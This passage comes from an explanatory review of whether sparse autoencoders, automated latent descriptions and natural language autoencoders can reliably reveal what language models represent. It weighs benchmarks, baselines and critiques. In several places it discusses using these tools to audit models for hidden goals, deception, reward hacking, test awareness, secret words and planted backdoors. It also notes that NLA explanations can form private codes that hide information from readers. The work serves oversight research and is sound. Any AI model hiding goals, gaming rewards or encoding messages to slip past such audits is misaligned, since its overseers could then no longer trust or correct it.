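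Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 caps the similarity to a chosen feature at about 0.3. The editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops support the researchers' view that the tests don't depend much on accurate directions, although a similarity of 0.3 is still far above chance.

The two baselines with frozen decoders still have fully trained encoders. The probing and description tests depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so a latent in these baselines could detect a real concept even though its decoder direction is random. The frozen encoder is therefore the better null model for those two tests, and it did clearly worse than the trained SAE. Its probing score was 0.14 above chance, nearly two-thirds of the trained SAE's 0.22. Such a high score from a random encoder makes the probing test less convincing,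 but the gap suggests that training adds something.

### Bad tests or bad autoencoders

Several of the critics blame the tests more than the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say much the same. Better measures, such as the range of tokens that activate a latent and its stability across seeds, do find differences. But much of the evidence that SAEs find real features came from the same tests the critics fault, so if those tests are weak, the case for SAEs is weaker too.

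The artificial data may also mislead. Korznikov and colleagues assumed that features occur independently, which they don't in real text. They argue that realism would only make the task harder, but that isn't obvious. TopK's large lead in their first experiment didn't carry over to real activations, which shows that results on artificial data can depend on how the data was generated. The ratio of features to dimensions also matters. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension. In a toy experiment with two per dimension, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs could recover the features almost perfectly with a suitable penalty. Nobody knows the ratio for a real language model. On a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best and the other three designs did poorly, so the failure isn't limited to one dataset.

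The most persuasive reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a practical way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of the features a model uses. Whether SAEs are more useful than simpler tools is a separate question, but some uses, such as Anthropic's search of training transcripts, clearly don't require a unique or complete list. An SAE trained with a different seed might have flagged different transcripts, but the flagged ones would still be worth reading.

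If a developer claims that a model has no hidden goal because it found no feature for one in an SAE, the claim depends on the dictionary being close to complete, and every study here gives some reason to doubt that. On Shi and colleagues' six-level scale for claims about features, the results mainly undermine the third level, the claim that a method has found a feature's actual direction. They don't rule out claims that activations contain certain information, or that steering along a particular direction changes behaviour, since researchers can test those without assuming that the dictionary is right.

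A developer could make such claims easier to judge by reporting whether the relevant latent reappears in SAEs trained with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and how partly random SAEs score on the same test. This takes little compute on small open models. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor. The same comparison would take more compute on a frontier model.

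## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

A developer could detect deception with a single SAE latent that reliably responds to it, without a complete list of the model's features. But a simple probe might do the job just as well with much less work. SAEs are worth using in safety work only if they can do something that simpler methods can't. Researchers have tested this mainly on two tasks: detecting a chosen concept in a text and steering a model towards one.

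### The point of a baseline

A baseline is a simple alternative that researchers run on the same task and data as the method they are testing. Suppose an SAE latent correctly classifies 90% of messages as toxic or harmless. If a baseline, such as a probe trained in a few seconds on the raw activations, gets 95%, the SAE hasn't helped with this task.

With plenty of data, a classifier trained on SAE latents would probably do worse than a probe trained on the raw activations. The SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack, and they usually contain less. An SAE might help when data is scarce. If one latent already matches the concept, a classifier needs only a few examples to find it, while a probe has to learn thousands of weights from scratch.

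Early laboratory papers seldom compared SAEs with simpler methods. One reason, according to Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, is that researchers relied on indirect measures such as reconstruction error, which are easy to calculate and improve. Another is probably that early researchers were testing whether SAEs could find readable features at all, and a baseline comparison needs a task with right and wrong answers. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only a few studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. Each covered a single example, and the baselines varied in rigour.

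### Probing with scarce or faulty data

Kantamneni and Engels, of MIT, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. They mainly used Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and DeepMind's Neel Nanda was the study's senior author. The check was therefore only partly external, though DeepMind had no obvious interest in a negative result.

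For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a classifier on those latents alone. They compared this SAE probe with five standard methods that used the raw activations, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing.

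To avoid choosing methods based on their test results, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated two researchers. One chose among the five standard methods, and the other could also choose an SAE probe. For each task, both picked the method that did best on validation data and then applied it to fresh test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first. An extra option can lower test performance because it sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

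The harder settings gave SAEs a better chance to show a head start:

- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Imbalanced data: one answer accounted for as little as 5% of the examples.
- Noisy data: up to half of the training labels were flipped at random.
- Shifted data: the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language. This covered eight tasks.

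SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the first three settings, however severe the problem. On shifted data they often did worse than logistic regression. One latent, for example, responded to mentions of living rooms and had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase. A developer who tested a "deception" latent only in English might therefore miss deception in French.

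In 2024, Anthropic reported that classifiers built on SAE latents slightly outperformed its baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check that result directly because they couldn't obtain the one dataset Anthropic had used. But they found a likely weakness in the baseline. Anthropic had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and had done the same with each entry of the raw activation. Single entries seldom stand for concepts, so their highest values are not very informative.

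Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that a weak baseline can inflate the apparent advantage of SAE probes. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the standard baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use the whole text but the baselines still couldn't, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell by more than half, to 8.7%, when the baselines could use the whole text too, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

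### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. The team was mostly from Stanford and included Potts, a defender of interpretability. They used descriptions of 500 concepts for each of four model layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they assembled 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that didn't, for less than a cent. The detection test also included harder texts that used a related word in the wrong sense.

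For steering, another AI model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give zero. A method therefore can't score well by making a model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. These are the averages across the four layers:

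| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |

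Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the direction. LoReFT and LoRA are forms of fine-tuning that train a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues had an interest in the older methods doing badly because they were comparing them with their own, although prompting also beat ReFT-r1 at steering.

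The SAE scored only 0.695 on detection, even though the 500 concepts were the published descriptions of its own latents. When the researchers instead used labelled texts to choose a latent for each concept, the score rose to 0.917. Much of the failure therefore came from the descriptions or the choice of latent, rather than from a lack of useful latents. But simply counting words scored 0.914, so the vocabulary of the texts probably revealed many of the concepts, and the detection test may have been too easy to separate the better methods.

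Good detection also didn't guarantee good steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst steering methods.

Prompting is a fair comparison when the goal is to make a chatbot mention baseball. It is less relevant to a safety test because it relies on the model's cooperation, which an evaluator who suspects deception can't count on. Difference in means is a more useful comparison for suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, and it resembles Anthropic's use of contrasting prompts on Claude Mythos Preview. On AxBench, difference in means had a clear but modest lead over SAEs, winning 58.7% of head-to-head steering comparisons.

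### Choosing better latents

SAE steering may have done badly because researchers picked the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to the input from latents that influence the output. One latent responded strongly to the word "primary". When they amplified it, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than writing about primary things. Amplifying a different latent, associated with "hair", produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

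They find useful latents by amplifying each one after a neutral opening such as "In my experience," and measuring whether the words associated with it become more likely. Latents that scored well on this test were mostly in later layers, and few of them also scored highly for responding to the input. A description based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly is therefore a poor guide to what the latent will do when amplified.

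Arad and colleagues kept only latents above a threshold and scored 0.546 and 0.470 at AxBench's two layers of Gemma 2 9B, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs there. But Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 even without the filter, so about three-quarters of the improvement at the second layer did not come from choosing better latents. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable AI judge may explain that part. They didn't rerun the competing methods, which might also have scored higher.

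In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of relying on the published descriptions. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several of the site's forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench. Prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for everyday control. They think its main value may be in confirming a latent's label, because steering tests cause and effect.

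Both defences rest on selected cases. Arad and colleagues' filter removes a concept from the average if its latent fails, whereas the AxBench scores for other methods cover every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 of the best-matching pairs per forum. Both studies show that some latents steer well, but an auditor usually starts with a particular concept, such as awareness of being tested, and can't switch to another if they don't find a good latent for it.

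Researchers are still working out which latents to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best strategy. Latents pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so adding them could help. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used how closely other latents' directions crowd around a latent to predict how hard it would be to steer. This method was moderately accurate and needs no test runs. On Qwen3-8B, however, it could only separate latents that worked from those that didn't, and it weakened in deep layers.

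### What SAEBench measures

Better SAEs might close the gap with simpler methods, but developers need a way to tell which SAEs are better. Many use SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. Its main tests of general quality are:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier can identify concepts from only a few latents |
| Automated interpretation | How well an AI-written description predicts when a latent is active |
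| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about something and leave related facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents for an irrelevant attribute makes a biased classifier less biased |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing latents for one category harms the classifier for that category but not the others |

In the spurious correlation removal (SCR) test, researchers might train a classifier to recognise doctors from texts in which every doctor is a man. The classifier partly learns to recognise men. If an SAE has separate latents for gender, removing them should make the classifier rely more on profession.

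SAEBench, a standard benchmark for new SAEs, later added a larger version of its probing test. This version uses 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, who had criticized SAEs, instead of the original five.

### An audit of the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether these tests can be trusted. Chanin, of University College London and Decode Research, had helped write SAEBench, so they were partly checking their own work.

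Chanin began the audit by running every test five times on the same SAE with different seeds, to measure how much the scores vary with random choices such as which examples to use. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two single scores must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be statistically significant. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094 and the required difference was 0.083, almost as large as the score itself. For the larger probing test with five latents, the average was 0.800 and the required difference was only 0.008.

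Consistent results don't show that a test measures the right thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features and compared each SAE's test scores with how closely its directions matched the true ones. At TPP's standard setting, which removes ten latents, its scores had essentially no correlation with how close the match was (−0.03). SCR did better at that setting (0.65), but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so SAEs that matched the true features more closely tended to score worse.

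Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly while they trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using both tests.

The remaining tests often failed to detect small differences. Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design and trained each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell the variants apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A developer who ran such a test once could easily adopt a new design because one seed happened to score well.

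The larger probing test was the most reliable, although sparse probing does little to distinguish between SAEs when they all score near the maximum. On the artificial data, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 at identifying single features with 16 latents, even though the SAEs varied considerably in how closely their directions matched the true ones.

This audit also has limitations. Chanin co-wrote the artificial benchmark, and real activations may behave differently. At its standard setting, SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the artificial model. The artificial data contain no language, so Chanin couldn't check automated interpretation or RAVEL against known features. Still, an outside researcher using SCR to compare two companies' SAEs could have recommended the worse one, which is a good reason to test outsiders' methods as carefully as developers'.

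### Readable latents and useful latents

Safety arguments often assume that a latent with a clear description is also a good way to control the model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested a version of this assumption. They trained 90 SAEs across three small models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and steering performance with AxBench's.

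The SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next word. This more than doubled the average steering score for each model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B. They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanished after this selection, with a coefficient of −0.069. But that coefficient relates interpretability to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the final steering score. More interpretable SAEs scored higher before selection, so they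 could still score higher afterward even if they improved no more than others.

The weak link between interpretability and steering scores may also reflect poor measures. SAEs trained on random models did well on this kind of interpretability score, and noise in the steering scores would weaken any real relationship. Readable latents may still be useful, but a clear description is weak evidence that a latent controls some behaviour, so a developer who claims that it does has to test that latent.

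### Finding concepts nobody had listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of the negative results but think those results concern the wrong use of SAEs. Detection and steering start with a known concept, for which researchers can write examples and train a probe. When researchers don't know what to look for, a probe is of little help, but an SAE offers thousands of candidate concepts, from which they can pick the ones that predict what they want to explain.

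Their main example is a study, also by Movva, of why some news headlines attract more clicks. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful. Another study used SAEs on the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and found that raters sometimes preferred toxic responses. This is closer to safety work, because a developer would want to know about that preference before training on the ratings.

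An unreliable latent also does less harm in this role. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE. The test can still come out right even if the latent missed half of the protest headlines. In detection, those misses would be errors in the final result.

Kantamneni and colleagues give some reason to doubt that SAEs beat simpler methods at discovery tasks, such as finding faults in datasets. Using one SAE latent, they found that the AI texts in a collection of human and AI writing were more likely to end with a full stop, so a classifier could succeed by checking the punctuation. Using another, they found signs that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled. They later found that they could reach both conclusions with ordinary logistic regression.

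But the SAE revealed the fault first both times, and a fault is much easier to find with a simple tool once one knows it exists. In the grammar case, the latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, as judged by a panel of three AI models. A fairer comparison would give one team SAEs and another only simple tools, without telling either what was wrong with the data.

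Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers will consider known concepts more important, and much safety work involves them. For example, when Anthropic searched training transcripts for signs of deception and reward hacking, it already knew which concepts it was looking for, so probes might have flagged the transcripts just as well. But it didn't know which particular tricks the model would use.

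A hidden goal fits the argument better, because an auditor may not know what it is and so can't train a probe for it. The auditor can use other methods to test any candidate goal an SAE turns up, but the value of a null result again depends on the SAE's detection rate.

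## Can plain-language explanations of model internals be trusted?

An auditor who finds an unfamiliar SAE latent still has to work out what it represents. An SAE may have 100,000 latents, so researchers usually have another language model write a short description of each. Newer tools skip the SAE and turn an activation directly into sentences. A large part of the appeal of both methods is that people can read the output without any training in interpretability, but a description can be easy to read and still be false.

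### How a model describes a latent

In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2. Researchers now use much the same procedure for latents:

1. They run a large collection of texts through the model and record where the latent is active.
2. They show a second model the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and ask what these have in common.
3. They give the resulting description to a model that hasn't seen the activations, and ask it to predict how active the latent will be on each token of some further passages.
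4. They compare the predictions with the real values. A closer match earns the description a higher score.

Predicting a value for every token takes a lot of compute. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes two versions that need less. In detection, the predicting model predicts only whether a passage activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, it predicts whether one highlighted token activates the latent.

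The score depends heavily on which passages the researchers use. Suppose a latent responds to visits to the vet, and its ten strongest examples all happen to involve dogs. The describing model writes "mentions of dogs". Across 10,000 passages, the description and the latent might line up like this:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage mentions a dog | 80 | 320 |
| Passage doesn't mention a dog | 120 | 9,480 |

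The description would get about 98% of its predictions right on the ten strongest examples and ten random passages, because few random passages mention dogs. It does badly on the full collection. Its precision is 20%, because the latent is active on only 80 of the 400 passages that mention a dog, and its recall is 40%, because those 80 are among 200 passages that activate the latent. An auditor who trusted the description and used the latent to find passages that mention dogs would miss 80% of them, and 60% of the flagged passages wouldn't mention a dog.

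Even a description with perfect precision and recall can be wrong about what a latent does. If researchers amplified this latent, the model might write about appointments and bills, or its output might not change because no later layer uses the latent. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2023 that their score can't distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely correlates with it, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

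### Testing the descriptions and the scores

The same year, outside researchers Huang, Geiger, Potts and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their observational test used recall and precision to measure whether a neuron activates on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. Their intervention test checked whether the concept affects the model's output through that neuron. Even the descriptions given with the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

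The neurons themselves are probably part of the problem, since no short phrase can correctly describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. SAE latents are supposed to be easier to describe, so the result doesn't automatically apply to them, but the method of describing and scoring them is nearly the same.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores used to judge explanations in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They damaged the labels marking which inputs contain a concept, either by deleting correct labels or by adding wrong ones. A sensible score should fall when this happens, but many common ones hardly changed.

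The vet example shows how that can happen. If half of the dog passages lost their labels at random, the latent would still be active on about 20% of those still labelled, so precision wouldn't change. If someone wrongly labelled another 400 passages as mentioning dogs, recall wouldn't fall, because the 80 correct matches would still count. Overall accuracy is even less useful for rare concepts. A description that fitted no passage would be correct for 98% of the 10,000 passages, while "mentions of dogs" would be correct for only 95.6%. A developer who reports a single score should therefore say which one it is and how they chose the test passages.

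### Scoring latents without describing them

A low score may also result from a poorly written description. Paulo and Belrose try to avoid this by leaving the description out. In their intruder test, an evaluator sees five passages, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from one of ten bands of activation strength, so the test also covers weaker examples.

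The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs trained on a small model, SmolLM2. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the strongest band. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same latents correlated with theirs at 0.83, so a language model can probably replace people in this test.

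This removes several arbitrary choices, such as how many examples the describing model is given. It also allows for a latent with a consistent pattern that nobody can sum up in a phrase. But a good result shows only that the passages have something in common, not what that is or whether the latent affects the model's output. The intruder activates some other latent, so it will often be about something quite different. An evaluator could easily tell four passages about dogs at the vet from one about steel without knowing whether the dogs or the vet activated the latent. The "trainers" latent that Heap and colleagues found in an untrained model would probably also pass.

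In an earlier, harder test, Paulo and Belrose replaced the real values of a running model's latents with values that another model had predicted from the latents' descriptions. The model should have worked almost as well as before if the descriptions captured everything important, but the results were mostly negative.

### Turning an activation into sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and another researcher, Slava Chalnev, independently arrived at something very similar. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h where a word would normally go in its prompt, and writes four or five snippets of text, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an estimate of the activation, R(z). Training tries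 to make the average squared error small:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original.

The formula does not require z to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a piece of text and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text breaks off. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of these summaries. The reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this warm start, and 60–80% by the end of training.

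The explanations sound like an account of a model's thoughts partly because Claude, without seeing any activations, was asked to write such accounts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully.

### How a false description can reconstruct well

Suppose an NLA had to describe only two activations, one from a text about dogs and one from a text about cats. If the verbalizer wrote "Paris" for dogs and "London" for cats, the reconstructor could learn the code and recover both perfectly. Anthropic's team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the NLAs for Claude seem to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

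Explanations can contain false claims even without a code, though. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced an explanation that included a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. The wrong title still identifies the topic as Korean history, so it can improve the reconstruction. The NLA's claims about themes were right more often than its claims about names or details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

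Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether an explanation identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. A description can identify something even if it is false. For example, "the guest drinking champagne" can pick out someone at a party even if their glass contains water.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this gap on one of Anthropic's released NLAs. The experiment used the NLA's reconstructor, as a stand-in for an ideal human reader, to pick which of several explanations best fitted an activation. The reconstructor ranked the correct explanation above explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent explanation with one false claim, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

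The second test had 35 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also had to treat the NLA's own explanation as the true account, although such explanations often contain mistakes. The false claims were about the conversation, so a human reader could check them against it. Claims about what the model intends matter most for safety and are harder to judge.

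A larger test had a similar result. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5 7B, changed each to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference. Paraphrasing whole explanations did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction depended mainly on the gist of the explanations.

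The 2% is a lower bound, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time in a control experiment. If the main test were equally insensitive, the true share would be around 7%, which is still low. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less reliably than the gist, so the verbalizer probably filled in many details that were not in the activation.

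Dingeto found private codes in a small artificial setting, where templates generated the texts and the right answers were known exactly. The codes developed in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor failed to recover most of the coded information from the same explanations. Denamganaï looked for such codes in the released NLA and didn't find them, so they are a risk to test for in each new NLA rather than a known fault of existing ones.

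Anthropic's own data fit these results fairly well. On average, deleting true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

More training may not improve the explanations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of training. Mossing works at Anthropic, and Bazzani did the work on its fellowship programme. All their measures improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became worse at mentioning plausible methods for solving maths problems and at revealing when a book was written. A developer who chose the NLA with the best reconstruction score could therefore end up with one that was less useful for auditing.

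### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

Even a true description may be of little use to an auditor if it only repeats what is in the transcript, which the auditor could read directly. The model that writes the description is itself a language model, so it can also fill gaps with what it learned in training instead of information from the internals it is describing.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for both problems before NLAs existed. Privileged information is their term for what someone can learn by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it. They studied two earlier verbalizers, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary language model, while LIT first trains the model to answer questions about activations.

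They began with tasks that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as naming a country's currency from the activations of a model that had read the country's name. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On a second model, Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both verbalizers. High scores on these tasks therefore don't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the model beyond its input.

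For a better test, the researchers needed facts that only the model under study had learned, so they trained it on biographies of invented people that gave each person's country, favourite food and favourite sport. In one version the details matched what the names suggested, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details so that the names were no longer a clue, its accuracy fell to 3%. With wholly invented names and details, both verbalizers scored zero on every question, although the model had learned the answers.

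They also reversed the roles, so that the verbalizer had learned the invented facts and the model under study hadn't. A faithful verbalizer should have had nothing to report, but LIT named people's favourite foods correctly 45% of the time. It had apparently identified the names from the activations and supplied the foods from what it had learned itself. Its scores of 12% to 28% on the other questions are weaker evidence, because each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would succeed at least 10% of the time.

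The zero scores are harder to interpret because the activations may not have held the answers in an easily readable form. In a follow-up, even a probe trained directly on the activations identified people's details only 18–38% of the time. The experiments also covered small models and older methods. They show that knowledge a verbalizer attributes to the model can come from the verbalizer itself, but not how often this happens with NLAs.

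Activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about an activation, have the same weakness. They can roughly reconstruct the text that produced the activation and then answer from it, as any reader of the text could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. To discourage it, they trained oracles on questions about what a model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. This and other changes made the answers less vague, but they still often included made-up details.

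Bauer and colleagues found that repeating a question helps. When they asked an oracle for a secret word that a model was hiding, it was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the words on which at least eight of ten answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. An auditor could take such an answer seriously, but could conclude very little from the lack of one in the other 80% of cases.

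Bauer and colleagues also defended oracles against an earlier finding that they were close to chance at detecting sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user. They found that the oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, but gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model really was sycophantic. On one such task its accuracy was 50%, while its AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff between yes and no, was 0.83.

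### Whether NLAs reveal anything new

NLAs have one advantage over oracles because researchers don't ask them leading questions. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks a user is Russian suggests an answer, so an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted is more convincing. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all the basic tests they used to track an NLA's progress, so those tests can't show that an NLA reveals anything that couldn't be inferred from the text.

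Bazzani and Mossing designed a test that might detect privileged information. They chose facts that could help a model predict the next word but that it isn't trained to report, such as a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B for these facts in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, it was more accurate when given NLA explanations of a few activations than when given the text itself. This looks like privileged information by Li and colleagues' definition.

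However, the verbalizer had a lot of extra training, and the Qwen that read the text had none. A fairer comparison would also train a copy of Qwen to describe authors from their text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor studying a small model could ask a bigger one instead. An auditor studying the world's most capable model couldn't do that, so an NLA would be most valuable there if the result held up.

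Outside researchers have also reported encouraging results. At the University of Southern Denmark, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested NLAs on four models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They combined activations as in a word analogy, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". The explanations mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. No single text had produced the combined activation, so the NLA couldn't have been repeating an input text.

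They also found that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, and that NLAs can largely recover what the fine-tuning was for. This is directly relevant to Li and colleagues' worry, because an NLA made before the fine-tuning can't have memorized what the model learned from it. However, reconstruction got noticeably worse after fine-tuning only in the largest of the four models, which is less encouraging for frontier models.

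The same worry applies to Anthropic's most impressive demonstration, in which AI agents had to work out why the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit reward-model errors behaved oddly. The model had learned about the errors from documents on an invented Oxford study. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, and the NLA's output sometimes included the study's name. Agents with an SAE did no better than agents without one.

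But Anthropic built that NLA from a copy of the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer had learned about the study too. Its mention of the study might have come from that training and not from the activation. The NLAs that read a later layer started with the same training and didn't mention the errors, which suggests that the activation was the source. The source matters for a claim about what the model was thinking at a given moment, though it may not matter much to an auditor who only wants leads.

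Auditors often want to know what caused a model's behaviour, and the outside evidence on this is less favourable. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers asked whether some feature of a prompt drove a model's behaviour, then checked by editing the prompt and running the model again. A predictor that also saw the output of interpretability tools, including NLAs, did no better than one that saw only the transcript. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. Where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools clearly helped with models that researchers had fine-tuned to have one odd trait, so success on such models may not carry over to ordinary behaviour.

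An NLA can also miss things that are in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether an oracle can put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same possibility for NLAs. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to name its trigger even when other methods can detect it. An explanation that doesn't mention deception is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

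### How Anthropic answers the doubts

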